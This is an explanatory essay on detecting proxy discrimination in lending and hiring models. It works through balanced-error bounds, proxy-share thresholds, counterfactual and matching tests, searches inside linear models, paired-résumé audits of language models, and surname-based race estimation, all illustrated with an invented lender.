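Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proved that the performance of such a classifier limits how badly any model can fail the four-fifths rule. They measure performance by the balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if a minority is 3% of the population, a classifier that assigns everyone to the majority is 97% accurate, but its BER is 0.5, the same as random guessing. For the invented lender, guessing B for the North and A for the South is wrong for 20% of each group, so the BER is 0.2.

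The proof treats a lending decision as a guess about group membership. Read every approval as a guess of A and every refusal as a guess of B. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the approval rates, the guess is wrong for $1-s_A$ of group A and $s_B$ of group B, so

$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{(1-s_A)+s_B}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s_A-s_B}{2}$$

A decision fails the four-fifths rule when $s_B$ is at most 0.8 times $s_A$, which makes $s_A$ at least 1.25 times $s_B$. The gap is then at least a quarter of $s_B$, and the BER is at most

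$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{s_B}{8}$$

If no classifier can predict the group from the inputs with a BER this low, then no model restricted to those inputs can fail the four-fifths rule while approving a share $s_B$ or more of group B. An auditor can check this without access to the model. At the officers' approval rate of 30% for group B, the limit is 0.4625. District alone gives a BER of 0.2, far below the limit, so the invented lender's inputs fail this test.

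Failing the test proves less than passing it, because it shows only that someone could build a model from these inputs that breaks the four-fifths rule, for example by approving everyone the classifier assigns to group A. The lender's actual model may not break the rule.

A pass is also inconclusive, because it shows only that the classifiers tried so far have failed. Feldman and colleagues found no disparate impact in data they had certified, but they checked with three classifiers, and a better one might find a pattern the others missed. The limit also becomes useless when few people are selected. If a bank approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.5 but the BER is 0.495, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire, which lowers the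 group's selection rate. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the theorem to thresholds other than 0.8, but the problem remains because the BER depends on the difference between the selection rates, while the legal guideline depends on their ratio.

### A test for concentrated pockets

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for the giveaways that averages hide. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The test takes one input and one group at a time:

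1. Divide the input into regions. For a category such as district, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor might use ten bands with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region and take the largest. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.
3. Compare this share with a threshold $T$. If it reaches the threshold, the input counts as a proxy for the group.

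The threshold is

$$T = \frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp}$$

where $p$ is the group's share of the whole population and $B$ is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. $B$ is a Bayes factor, the number by which learning someone's region multiplies the odds that they belong to the group. Those odds start at $p/(1-p)$. Multiplying them by $B$ and converting the result back into a share gives $T$.

Group B makes up half of the invented lender's applicants, so the odds that an applicant belongs to it start at 1 to 1. Among applicants from the North, the group's share is 80%, so the odds are 4 to 1. Knowing that an applicant is from the North therefore multiplies the odds by 4, which is evidence of strength $B = 4$. An auditor whose threshold for $B$ is 4 or lower will flag district as a possible proxy.

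For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the odds start at 3 to 97. The same $B$ of 4 raises them to 12 to 97, so $T$ is 12/109, or 11%. A flat threshold of 80% would require a $B$ of 129 for this group, about 32 times the $B$ required for a group that makes up half the population. Sharma adjusts the threshold because a flat one would miss most proxies for small minorities.

The drawback is that the test can flag regions where few people belong to the group. If 11% of the people in a region are members, a lender that marks the region down mostly harms non-members. In Sharma's results on the Adult data, with $B$ set at 19, the test flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category of "other" races, although only 20% of the people from there belonged to that category, compared with 0.8% of the whole dataset. Calling the country a proxy under the causal or historical definitions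 would take much more argument.

Sharma also compared the test with older measures on artificial data, in which 20% of people belonged to the group and $B$ was again 19, for a threshold of 0.826. In each artificial input, the most revealing region was built to reach exactly that share:

| Where the group's members are | Largest share found | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
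| Share rises steadily with the input | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.91 |
| Pocket in the middle of the range | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.52 |
| A value that only 1% of people have | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.51 |

AUC is the probability that a random member of the group ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The new measure gives similar readings for all three patterns, while each of the others shows almost no association for at least one. However, all three readings fall short of the threshold they were built to reach. The comparison also somewhat understates what AUC can detect, because Sharma calculated it for the pocket by ranking people on the raw input, and a decision tree would have found the pocket easily. The rare value is a better argument for the test, because any measure that averages over everyone will give little weight to 1% of them.

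Which inputs are kept depends heavily on $B$, which the lender chooses. Sharma suggests choosing it by looking at the values for inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This would make decisions more consistent, but a lender could also set $B$ just high enough to keep every input it wants.

The test doesn't cover combinations of inputs, as Sharma acknowledges, so an auditor who uses it still needs the classifier. Suppose the invented lender had three inputs like district, each providing evidence of strength 4 and unrelated to the others within either group. With $B$ set at 19, all three would pass. But the odds that an applicant with the telltale value of all three belongs to group B would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

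### Whether the input predicts the outcome within each group

Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a test that, unlike these measures, takes account of the outcome. The test in effect applies Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy. The lender measures how well an input predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, then does the same among applicants from a single group (Upstart has to estimate who belongs to which group). An input that loses most of its predictive power within the group is probably a proxy.

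In Upstart's example, a model might learn that people named James and Mary repay loans less often than people named Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were the most common baby names of the 1950s, so the names may only be a proxy for age. Among people of the same age, those named James should be no riskier than those named Michael.

The invented lender's district input fails this test too. Real inputs tend to predict partly through group membership and partly for other reasons. If better collateral raised the South's approval rates by 10 points within each group, the overall gap between districts would be 28 points, and 10 of those would remain after accounting for group membership. District would therefore keep just over a third of its predictive power. It would still be a proxy under Upstart's definition, which requires the power to come "mostly" from group membership, even though part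 of what it measures is a legitimate reason to lend.

Sharma criticizes this kind of test because the verdict on an input changes with the outcome the lender wants to predict. An input could also reveal the group almost perfectly and still pass, as long as it has some separate connection to repayment. (Sharma's paper does not describe Upstart's own practice.)

Like the averaging method, the test is vulnerable to prejudice in the records. If the officers had been harsher on group B in the North than in the South, district would predict approval within group B, and the test would treat that as evidence in favour of using district.

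### When strong proxies lead to unfair predictions

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran controlled experiments on how much proxy capacity matters. They took seven standard datasets and measured how well a classifier could predict a protected attribute from the other inputs. They then corrupted the training data by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced record-keeper might. Finally, they trained ordinary models on the corrupted data and tested them on data they had left alone. The gaps below are the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's:

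| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, original data | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
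| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The X-rays reveal a patient's gender almost perfectly, but a model trained on the original diagnoses had practically no gap. The gap rose to 0.48 when every positive diagnosis for women in the training data was wrong. Strong proxies let a model reproduce false outcomes for the group they came from. With weak proxies, as in Folktables, the model can't distinguish the groups well enough to do this, so the false outcomes lower its true positive rate for both.

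The datasets differ in many other ways, so the table alone can't show that proxies are responsible. Ceccon and colleagues therefore removed inputs from Adult and Folktables one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the attribute. As the attribute became harder to predict, corrupting the outcomes had less effect on the gap, especially in Adult, where the proxies had been stronger. This is better evidence than the table, but it still concerns artificial errors, and the "original" outcomes may contain real prejudice that nobody has measured.

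The researchers combine the AUC with measures of biased outcomes and underrepresentation in a Data Bias Profile, meant to warn developers before they train a model. Given these results, a developer whose data contains strong proxies should worry most about who recorded the outcomes and how. For example, a postcode that reveals a protected attribute is a greater concern for a lender predicting its own officers' past approvals than an X-ray that reveals one is for a hospital with reliable diagnoses.

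### Removing, adjusting or justifying a flagged input

Lenders typically remove an input they have identified as a proxy. The invented lender loses no accuracy by doing so, because district has no other use. More often, removing a proxy reduces accuracy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observe that criteria relevant to a decision are often reliable proxies too. Withholding them makes decisions less accurate for everybody.

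A lender can instead adjust the input. Length of credit history helps to predict repayment, but a very long one shows that the applicant is old. Capping the recorded length hides this and keeps some of the useful information. Sharma automates this with a second model, a "feature adjuster", that calculates a correction for each person from their other inputs. Training minimizes the protected group's largest share of the people in any region of the corrected input, plus a penalty for large corrections. The adjuster needs people's group membership only for training.

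Sharma tried this on Californian census data. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and education was a proxy for a racial category that made up 12% of people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the category's share was at least 29%, just over the threshold for a $B$ of 3. At a medium penalty, the adjuster cut the largest share to about 16% and kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added. Adding enough random noise for a similar reduction removed all of that added accuracy.

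These results look better than they are, because the adjuster calculates its correction from inputs that the final model also receives. A flexible enough model could work out the correction and recover the original input exactly. The adjusted input passes the test by itself, but the full set of inputs carries just as much information about race as before. Sharma reports how the adjustment affected accuracy and the largest share, but not whether it narrowed any gap in predictions between groups.

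The remaining option is to keep the input and defend it. US lenders have done this successfully with credit scores, which differ between racial groups. According to Kumar and colleagues, no disparate-impact challenge to credit scores had succeeded by 2022, partly because regulators interpreted business necessity generously and lenders could credibly argue that using scores let them extend credit to more minority applicants than other methods did. The federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer provides for disparate-impact claims, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as allowing them.

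EU law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, which includes decisions based on a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy has to sex. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that a statistical association isn't enough, however strong. Courts tend to ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. Being a husband meets that standard for sex, but coming from Laos probably doesn't meet it for ethnicity, despite the perfect match in the census data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin. The claimant must also show that the criterion significantly influenced the decision, which no test of the inputs alone can establish.

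## Testing whether the trained model uses a proxy

A model can use a proxy if its inputs reveal group membership. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to run the trained model or examine how it calculates its scores. The tests differ mainly in what the auditor changes about a person and what else the auditor assumes would change with it.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The simplest test is to change the protected attribute in a person's record, leave everything else alone, and compare the model's two outputs. The invented lender's group-aware model fails this test because it scores an applicant from group B at 0.30, but scores the same applicant at 0.60 when the auditor changes the B to an A.

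A blind model always passes the attribute test, because changing an input it never receives can't affect its output. The lender's blind model scores an applicant from the North at 0.36 in either group. If the auditor changes the district to the South, the score rises by 0.18. The attribute test detects none of this difference, which in these data comes entirely from district's association with group.

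Changing the district isn't enough either. An auditor who saw only the two scores couldn't tell whether the score moved by 0.18 because the model used the district as a proxy or because homes in the South were better collateral.

An edited record may also combine attributes that rarely occur together. Almost all husbands in the Adult census data are male, so a model trained on those data has been fitted to very few female husbands, and its output for one means little. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) criticizes tests that only flip the attribute because they miss proxies and can produce unrealistic people.

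### Removing the attribute's traces from the other inputs

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, erase the information about group from the other inputs and measure how much worse the model then performs. The auditor needs records that include each person's group and a way to submit altered records to the model, but doesn't need to see its code or retrain it. The procedure is:

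1. Compare how each input is distributed in the different groups.
2. Shift the groups' values to a common distribution midway between them, changing the data as little as possible. For a numerical input, people keep their rank within their own group. With two groups, someone at the 90th percentile of income in group B receives the average of the two groups' 90th percentiles.
3. Run the model on the altered records. The drop in accuracy is the attribute's indirect influence.

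In the invented data, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the South. The auditor brings both groups to the midpoint of 50% by relabelling 150 members of A as living in the North and 150 members of B as living in the South. With its cut-off of 0.45, the blind model matched 590 of the officers' 1,000 decisions on the original records. On the altered records it matches about 500, as many as a coin toss would. The drop of about 9 percentage points measures the indirect influence of group on a model that never receives it.

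Adler and colleagues found a similar contrast in a decision tree trained on the Adult data. Randomly shuffling the values for sex, as an earlier method does, changed almost none of the tree's predictions, but removing the traces of sex from the other inputs changed 13% of them. For race, the figures were almost zero and 8%.

Because the procedure alters one input at a time, it can't guarantee that it removes all information about the protected attribute. It would not change the data on the French and German speakers described earlier, because language and country, taken separately, are distributed the same way among immigrants and non-immigrants.

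The results are also hard to interpret when the model is poor. On the German Credit data, the ranking of inputs by influence was close to arbitrary. Counting changed predictions instead of lost accuracy gave a steadier ranking. The method also does not distinguish a proxy from a legitimate input that happens to differ between groups. If one group has more debt, equalizing debt between the groups will make a good model less accurate, and the method will count that loss as the influence of group membership.

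### Matching people across groups

FlipTest compares each member of one group with a similar member of the other, which avoids invented people as far as possible. The auditor needs both groups' inputs, access to the model's decisions, and a measure of how different two people are. An optimal transport algorithm pairs members of the two groups so that the total difference between counterparts is as small as possible. FlipTest then lists the people the model refuses while accepting their counterparts and, separately, the people it accepts while refusing their counterparts.

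For the invented lender, the best matching pairs 100 members of A with 100 members of B in the North, and does the same in the South. The remaining 300 members of B are in the North and have to be matched with members of A in the South. The blind model refuses all 300 and approves all their counterparts. The other list, of members of B who are approved while their counterparts are refused, is empty.

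Black and colleagues tried FlipTest on a model that predicted who in Chicago was likely to be involved in a shooting. They had deliberately biased the model by making it rely on narcotics arrests. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only four had white counterparts whom it marked as high risk. The test also identified the source of the bias, because narcotics arrests were the input that differed most between the 1,290 and their counterparts.

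The difference in length between the two lists is the gap in selection rates. FlipTest also provides the lists themselves, which can be long even when the gap is small. In a second experiment, on artificial data, a model trained to equalize hiring rates hired 27% of men and 30% of women. It still rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected, out of 10,000. The model had achieved near-equal rates by favoring long hair, which benefited long-haired men and harmed short-haired women.

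Being on a list doesn't make someone a victim of discrimination. The 715 rejected women had much less work experience than their counterparts, which is normally a good reason to prefer the counterparts. The lists also depend on the measure of difference, and no measure is obviously correct. Exact matching is slow for large datasets and changes a lot from sample to sample, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. When they gave the network two identical populations, where both lists should have been empty, each list contained about 3% of people. In the hiring experiment the lists contained 7% and 12% of the women, so approximation error is unlikely to explain them fully.

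### Counterfactuals from a causal model

A person who had belonged to another group might have lived somewhere else, gone to a different school and earned a different salary. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose changing all of these along with the attribute. A prediction $\hat Y$ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with inputs $x$ in group $g$ and for any other group $g'$,

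$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}(U)=y \mid x,g) = P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}(U)=y \mid x,g)$$

Here $U$ stands for background facts about the person that group membership doesn't affect, and the arrow means setting the group to a given value. The auditor must supply a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how group and background facts produce each input. The auditor then infers the person's background facts from their record, changes the group, and recalculates the inputs and the prediction.

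This test can disagree with a simple flip in both directions. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurance model that ignores race and charges more for red cars passes the flip test but is counterfactually unfair, because it overcharges members of that race. A model that uses race to correct for the preference fails the flip test. It is counterfactually fair because changing a driver's race would also change how likely they were to choose a red car, and the two effects on the price cancel out.

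The weak point is the causal model. Take a member of group A who lives in the South and scores 0.54. To calculate the score this applicant would have had as a member of B, the auditor has to know where they would have lived. All four assumptions below fit the invented lender's records perfectly:

| Assumption | Chance of still living in the South | Expected score as a member of B |
|---|---|---|
| People have a taste for the South that would be the same in either group | 25% | 0.405 |
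| A person's district in one group has no bearing on their district in the other | 20% | 0.396 |
| Everyone in A who chose the South would have avoided it as a member of B | 0% | 0.36 |
| District affects group and not the reverse, as with a religion that people pick up from neighbours | 100% | 0.54 |

The expected change ranges from 0 to 0.18, so the model can pass or fail depending on an assumption that can't be checked against the records. An experiment that assigned people to groups at random could rule out the last assumption but couldn't distinguish between the other three. Kusner and colleagues describe such equations as generally unfalsifiable and recommend treating them as conjectures.

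"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) reports a test of a blind model on a survey of 21,790 US law students. The model predicted first-year grades from an entrance exam score and earlier grades, without using race or sex. The paper's causal model assumed that race, sex and a hidden quantity called knowledge affected the exam score and both sets of grades. Changing students' race in the causal model and recalculating their exam scores and earlier grades shifted the blind model's predictions, though by less than those of a model that used race. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions. A model that used only the inferred knowledge was fair by construction but less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 compared with 0.894 for the blind model. These results hold only if the causal model is right.

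Auditors can at least measure how much their results depend on the causal model. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) provides tools to calculate the worst error that hidden common causes of a given strength could produce. Models built to be counterfactually fair held up better in this analysis than ordinary or blind ones. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), auditors also face the more basic choice of which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

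Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prefer to intervene on the proxy rather than on the protected attribute, because nobody can run an experiment that reassigns people's race, whereas changing a name or an address is feasible. They define a model as free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of its predictions stays the same whatever value the proxy is set to. If an auditor designates district as a proxy, the invented lender's model fails this test by 0.18.

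An intervention on the proxy must also change any inputs that the proxy affects. Suppose living in the South raises the recorded value of an applicant's home by $50,000, and the model adds 0.002 to the score for each $1,000. Moving to the South then adds 0.10 to the score even if district isn't an input, so deleting a proxy doesn't necessarily remove its influence. The developer could cancel the effect here by including district with a coefficient of −0.10.

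Kilbertus and colleagues also let the auditor declare some causal paths from group to prediction acceptable. Berkeley, for example, admitted a smaller share of women than men because women had applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Someone who considers choice of department legitimate will see no discrimination by the university, but someone who blames discrimination for that choice may disagree. The researchers proved that tests based only on the statistical relationships between group, inputs, outcomes and predictions cannot, in general, settle whether group influences a prediction along an unacceptable path, because two different causal explanations can produce identical data.

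### Searching inside the model

An auditor who can read the model's code can look for proxies without a causal account of society. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use as a calculation inside the model whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final output. They measure influence by replacing the result with the one for another person, chosen at random, and seeing how often the output changes.

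They look inside the model mainly because its outcomes may not reveal a proxy. They imagine a shop that sends adverts for baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To hide this, the shop also sends the adverts to other customers, who rarely look at them, so that pregnant and non-pregnant customers receive them equally often. Comparing the two groups' adverts would not reveal the targeting, but the code still contains a calculation that predicts pregnancy and determines who gets an advert. Looking inside the model would also catch a lender whose bonus for first-time borrowers offsets a penalty on a minority district.

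Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to models of the form $\hat Y = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$. A component $P$ is any part of this sum, including fractions of individual terms:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

A component's association with the protected attribute is the square of their correlation, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of $\hat Y$. The auditor sets a minimum for each, and an optimization algorithm searches for a component that meets both. The invented lender's model consists only of district, so district has an influence of 1. Its association with group is 0.6², or 0.36.

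The search is more useful when a model has many inputs. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. Their protected attribute was the difference between a community's percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73. The algorithm found a component of 58 inputs with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. A reviewer checking one input at a time would have missed this stronger proxy. Removing any one input would also have had little effect, because the others could largely replace it.

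The same search found only weak proxies in a model built to imitate the one Chicago police used to predict who might be involved in a shooting. No component with an association above about 0.04 had much influence. Much of the proxy use came from an indicator of gang membership, which the researchers thought was a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Their method lets an auditor exempt such an input and search what remains, but people have to decide which inputs to exempt.

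Choosing the thresholds for association and influence also takes judgement. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either much above 0.05, which is strict, since an association of 0.05 is a correlation of only about 0.22. The exact search can also fail numerically. A faster approximation never misses a proxy but raises false alarms because it overestimates influence, by three- or fourfold in the Chicago data. Results also depend on how the developer wrote the program, so two models with identical outputs may get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's outputs can meet a set of reasonable requirements.

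Datta and colleagues, like FlipTest, assume that whoever runs the model isn't trying to evade detection. In general, a developer who knows which test an auditor will use can make a model look neutral under it.

### Paired résumés for language models

Some employers now use large language models to screen applicants. These models read the whole résumé, usually including the name, so changing the name alone can change the result. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades by sending pairs of matching applications under different names. In one US experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

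Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modelled their audit of 14 language models on that experiment. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level job postings, with the same education, work history, age and sex in each pair but one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. A second set of pairs varied sex. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points:

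| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | Not significant |
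| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names or men. Every model released since then either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align later models with human values overcorrected at first and then improved. That is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and didn't test what caused the change.

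Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer carry no information about the gap, so the study used McNemar's test, which counts only the others. If $b$ pairs favour one group and $c$ favour the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, which gives 186.

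By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. The researchers turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, for two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

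The five included GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model. Gao and colleagues' DeepSeek model preferred women for interviews, so a model family that favours women at one stage of hiring may favour men at another. The two audits also gave the models different material. Keita and colleagues added stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which accounted for a good part of the gap. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they kept the descriptions fixed and changed only the name, title and pronouns. This raised men's estimates detectably in three of four models in the recruiter role and one of four in the expert role. Where detectable, this effect made up between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

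Other studies add to the disagreement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in the job description. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. They also cite a study that found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. An employer can't assume that a result for one model, task and prompt applies to its own system.

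### What a name signals

A name is a proxy for race or sex, but Keita and colleagues note that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. If a model favors Emily over Lakisha, it may be responding to race, the social class the names suggest, or both. Using many names prevents one unusual name from driving the result, but it doesn't separate race from income if the distinctively Black names in the sample also suggest lower incomes on average. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments with names as changing the perception of race, which is only one aspect of race.

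The two names in a pair may not indicate group membership equally clearly. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from complete applications, which listed affiliations as well as names. The models recognized the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white versions may therefore mean comparing a Black applicant with one whose race is unclear.

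A résumé with no name is a useful third comparison, alongside versions with male and female names. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant lower scores with either a male or a female name than with no name, while another gave a well-qualified applicant higher scores with either. Comparing only the male and female versions would show little or no difference in such cases, even though the name affected the score.

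Averages can also hide instability. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although the net gap was only 3 points. Some of those reversals may be unrelated to race, since small edits of any kind can change a language model's answer. An auditor could check this by also comparing pairs of white names. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

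An employer that deletes names before screening will pass any audit that varies only the name, just as a blind lending model passes the attribute test. The rest of the résumé may still indicate race through memberships, languages or writing style. Keita and colleagues cite research in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

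## Auditing when the protected attribute is not recorded

An auditor who sends out paired résumés assigns each invented applicant to a group, but most other tests use records of real people, which often omit the protected attribute. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Where an institution may ask, people may decline to answer. Even the hiring company pymetrics, which audits its own models, lacks race data for some candidates. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that age and gender aren't special categories. Comparing men with women is therefore legally easier than comparing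 ethnic groups.

### Estimating race from surname and address

In the United States, auditors often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care when patients' records didn't include race. Lenders now rely on it too, along with a version that adds first names, according to Sharma, and Meta uses it in its ad-delivery system.

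BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then updates them using the person's address. For surname $s$, area $a$ and group $r$,

$$P(r \mid s,a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(a \mid r')}$$

Here $P(a \mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. As in the invented lender's data, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the North. For a Northern applicant with this surname, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for B and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for A. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is therefore 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. If the applicant lived in the South, that probability would be 27%.

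The formula assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. That assumption fails if, for example, the members of B with this surname are mostly wealthy families in the South. Census figures also describe residents, not loan applicants. If members of B in the North rarely apply for loans, 86% is too high for applicants.

### Why the estimated disparity can be too large or too small

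Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong disparity. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender knows only each applicant's district, and correctly assigns a 0.8 probability of belonging to B to everyone in the North and 0.2 to everyone in the South. Weighting by probability counts each Northern applicant as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A. The officers approved 180 applicants in the North and 270 in the South, so the auditor estimates 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 270 = 198 approvals out of 500 for B, or 39.6%. The estimate for A is 50.4%. The estimated gap is therefore 10.8 percentage points, when the true gap is 30, and the estimated impact ratio is 0.79, when the true ratio is 0.5.

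The error arises because weighting treats everyone in a district as equally likely to be approved, whatever their group. In fact, the officers approved 60% of A and 30% of B in each district. If the probabilities are accurate,

$$\text{true gap} = \text{estimated gap} + \frac{E[q(1-q)\,d\,]}{p(1-p)}$$

where $q$ is a person's probability of belonging to B, $p$ is B's share of all applicants, and $E$ means the average over applicants. The term $d$ is A's approval rate minus B's among people with the same surname and area (here, just the same district). For the officers' decisions, the correction is 0.16 × 0.30/0.25 = 0.192, which added to 0.108 gives the true 0.30.

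The direction of the error therefore depends on $d$. The estimated gap is too small if members of A are approved more often than members of B with the same surname and area, and too large if they are approved less often. Weighting is exact if group makes no difference to approval once surname and area are known. This is true of the lender's blind model, which uses only district, but a real model also uses inputs such as income, which may differ between neighbours from different groups.

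Some auditors instead assign people to groups by a cut-off, such as counting everyone with a probability above 0.5 as a member of B. The table compares the two methods' results in percentage points. The last row describes a hypothetical lender that approves 30% of A and 40% of B in the North, and 60% of A and 70% of B in the South.

| Decisions | True gap | Weighting | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
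| Loan officers | 30 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Blind model | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Hypothetical lender | 8 | 14.4 | 24 |

The hypothetical lender's true impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but weighting gives an estimate of 0.75, which fails it. Sorting applicants by a cut-off is even less accurate because it compares all of the North with all of the South. It is more accurate than weighting for the loan officers only because it exaggerates the role of district, which partly offsets the gap it misses within each district. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 would leave every applicant here unclassified. In real data, it would keep mainly people from highly segregated areas, who may differ from the rest of their group.

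Weighting is the better default, since the auditor can at least state the assumption that makes it exact. But the auditor can't check that assumption without knowing some people's actual group. The district totals alone are consistent with the officers having approved anywhere from 80 to 280 members of B, so the true gap could be anywhere from 58 points in favour of A to 22 points in favour of B.

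Proxies are also harder to find when group membership is estimated. Suppose every member of a certain club belongs to B, and the members are spread between the districts like the rest of B. Their average estimated probability of belonging to B is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so club membership looks like a moderate proxy when it is a perfect one. Sharma shows that accurate probabilities pull estimates towards the group's overall share, and suggests lowering the threshold for flagging an input to compensate.

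### Surveys and data held by others

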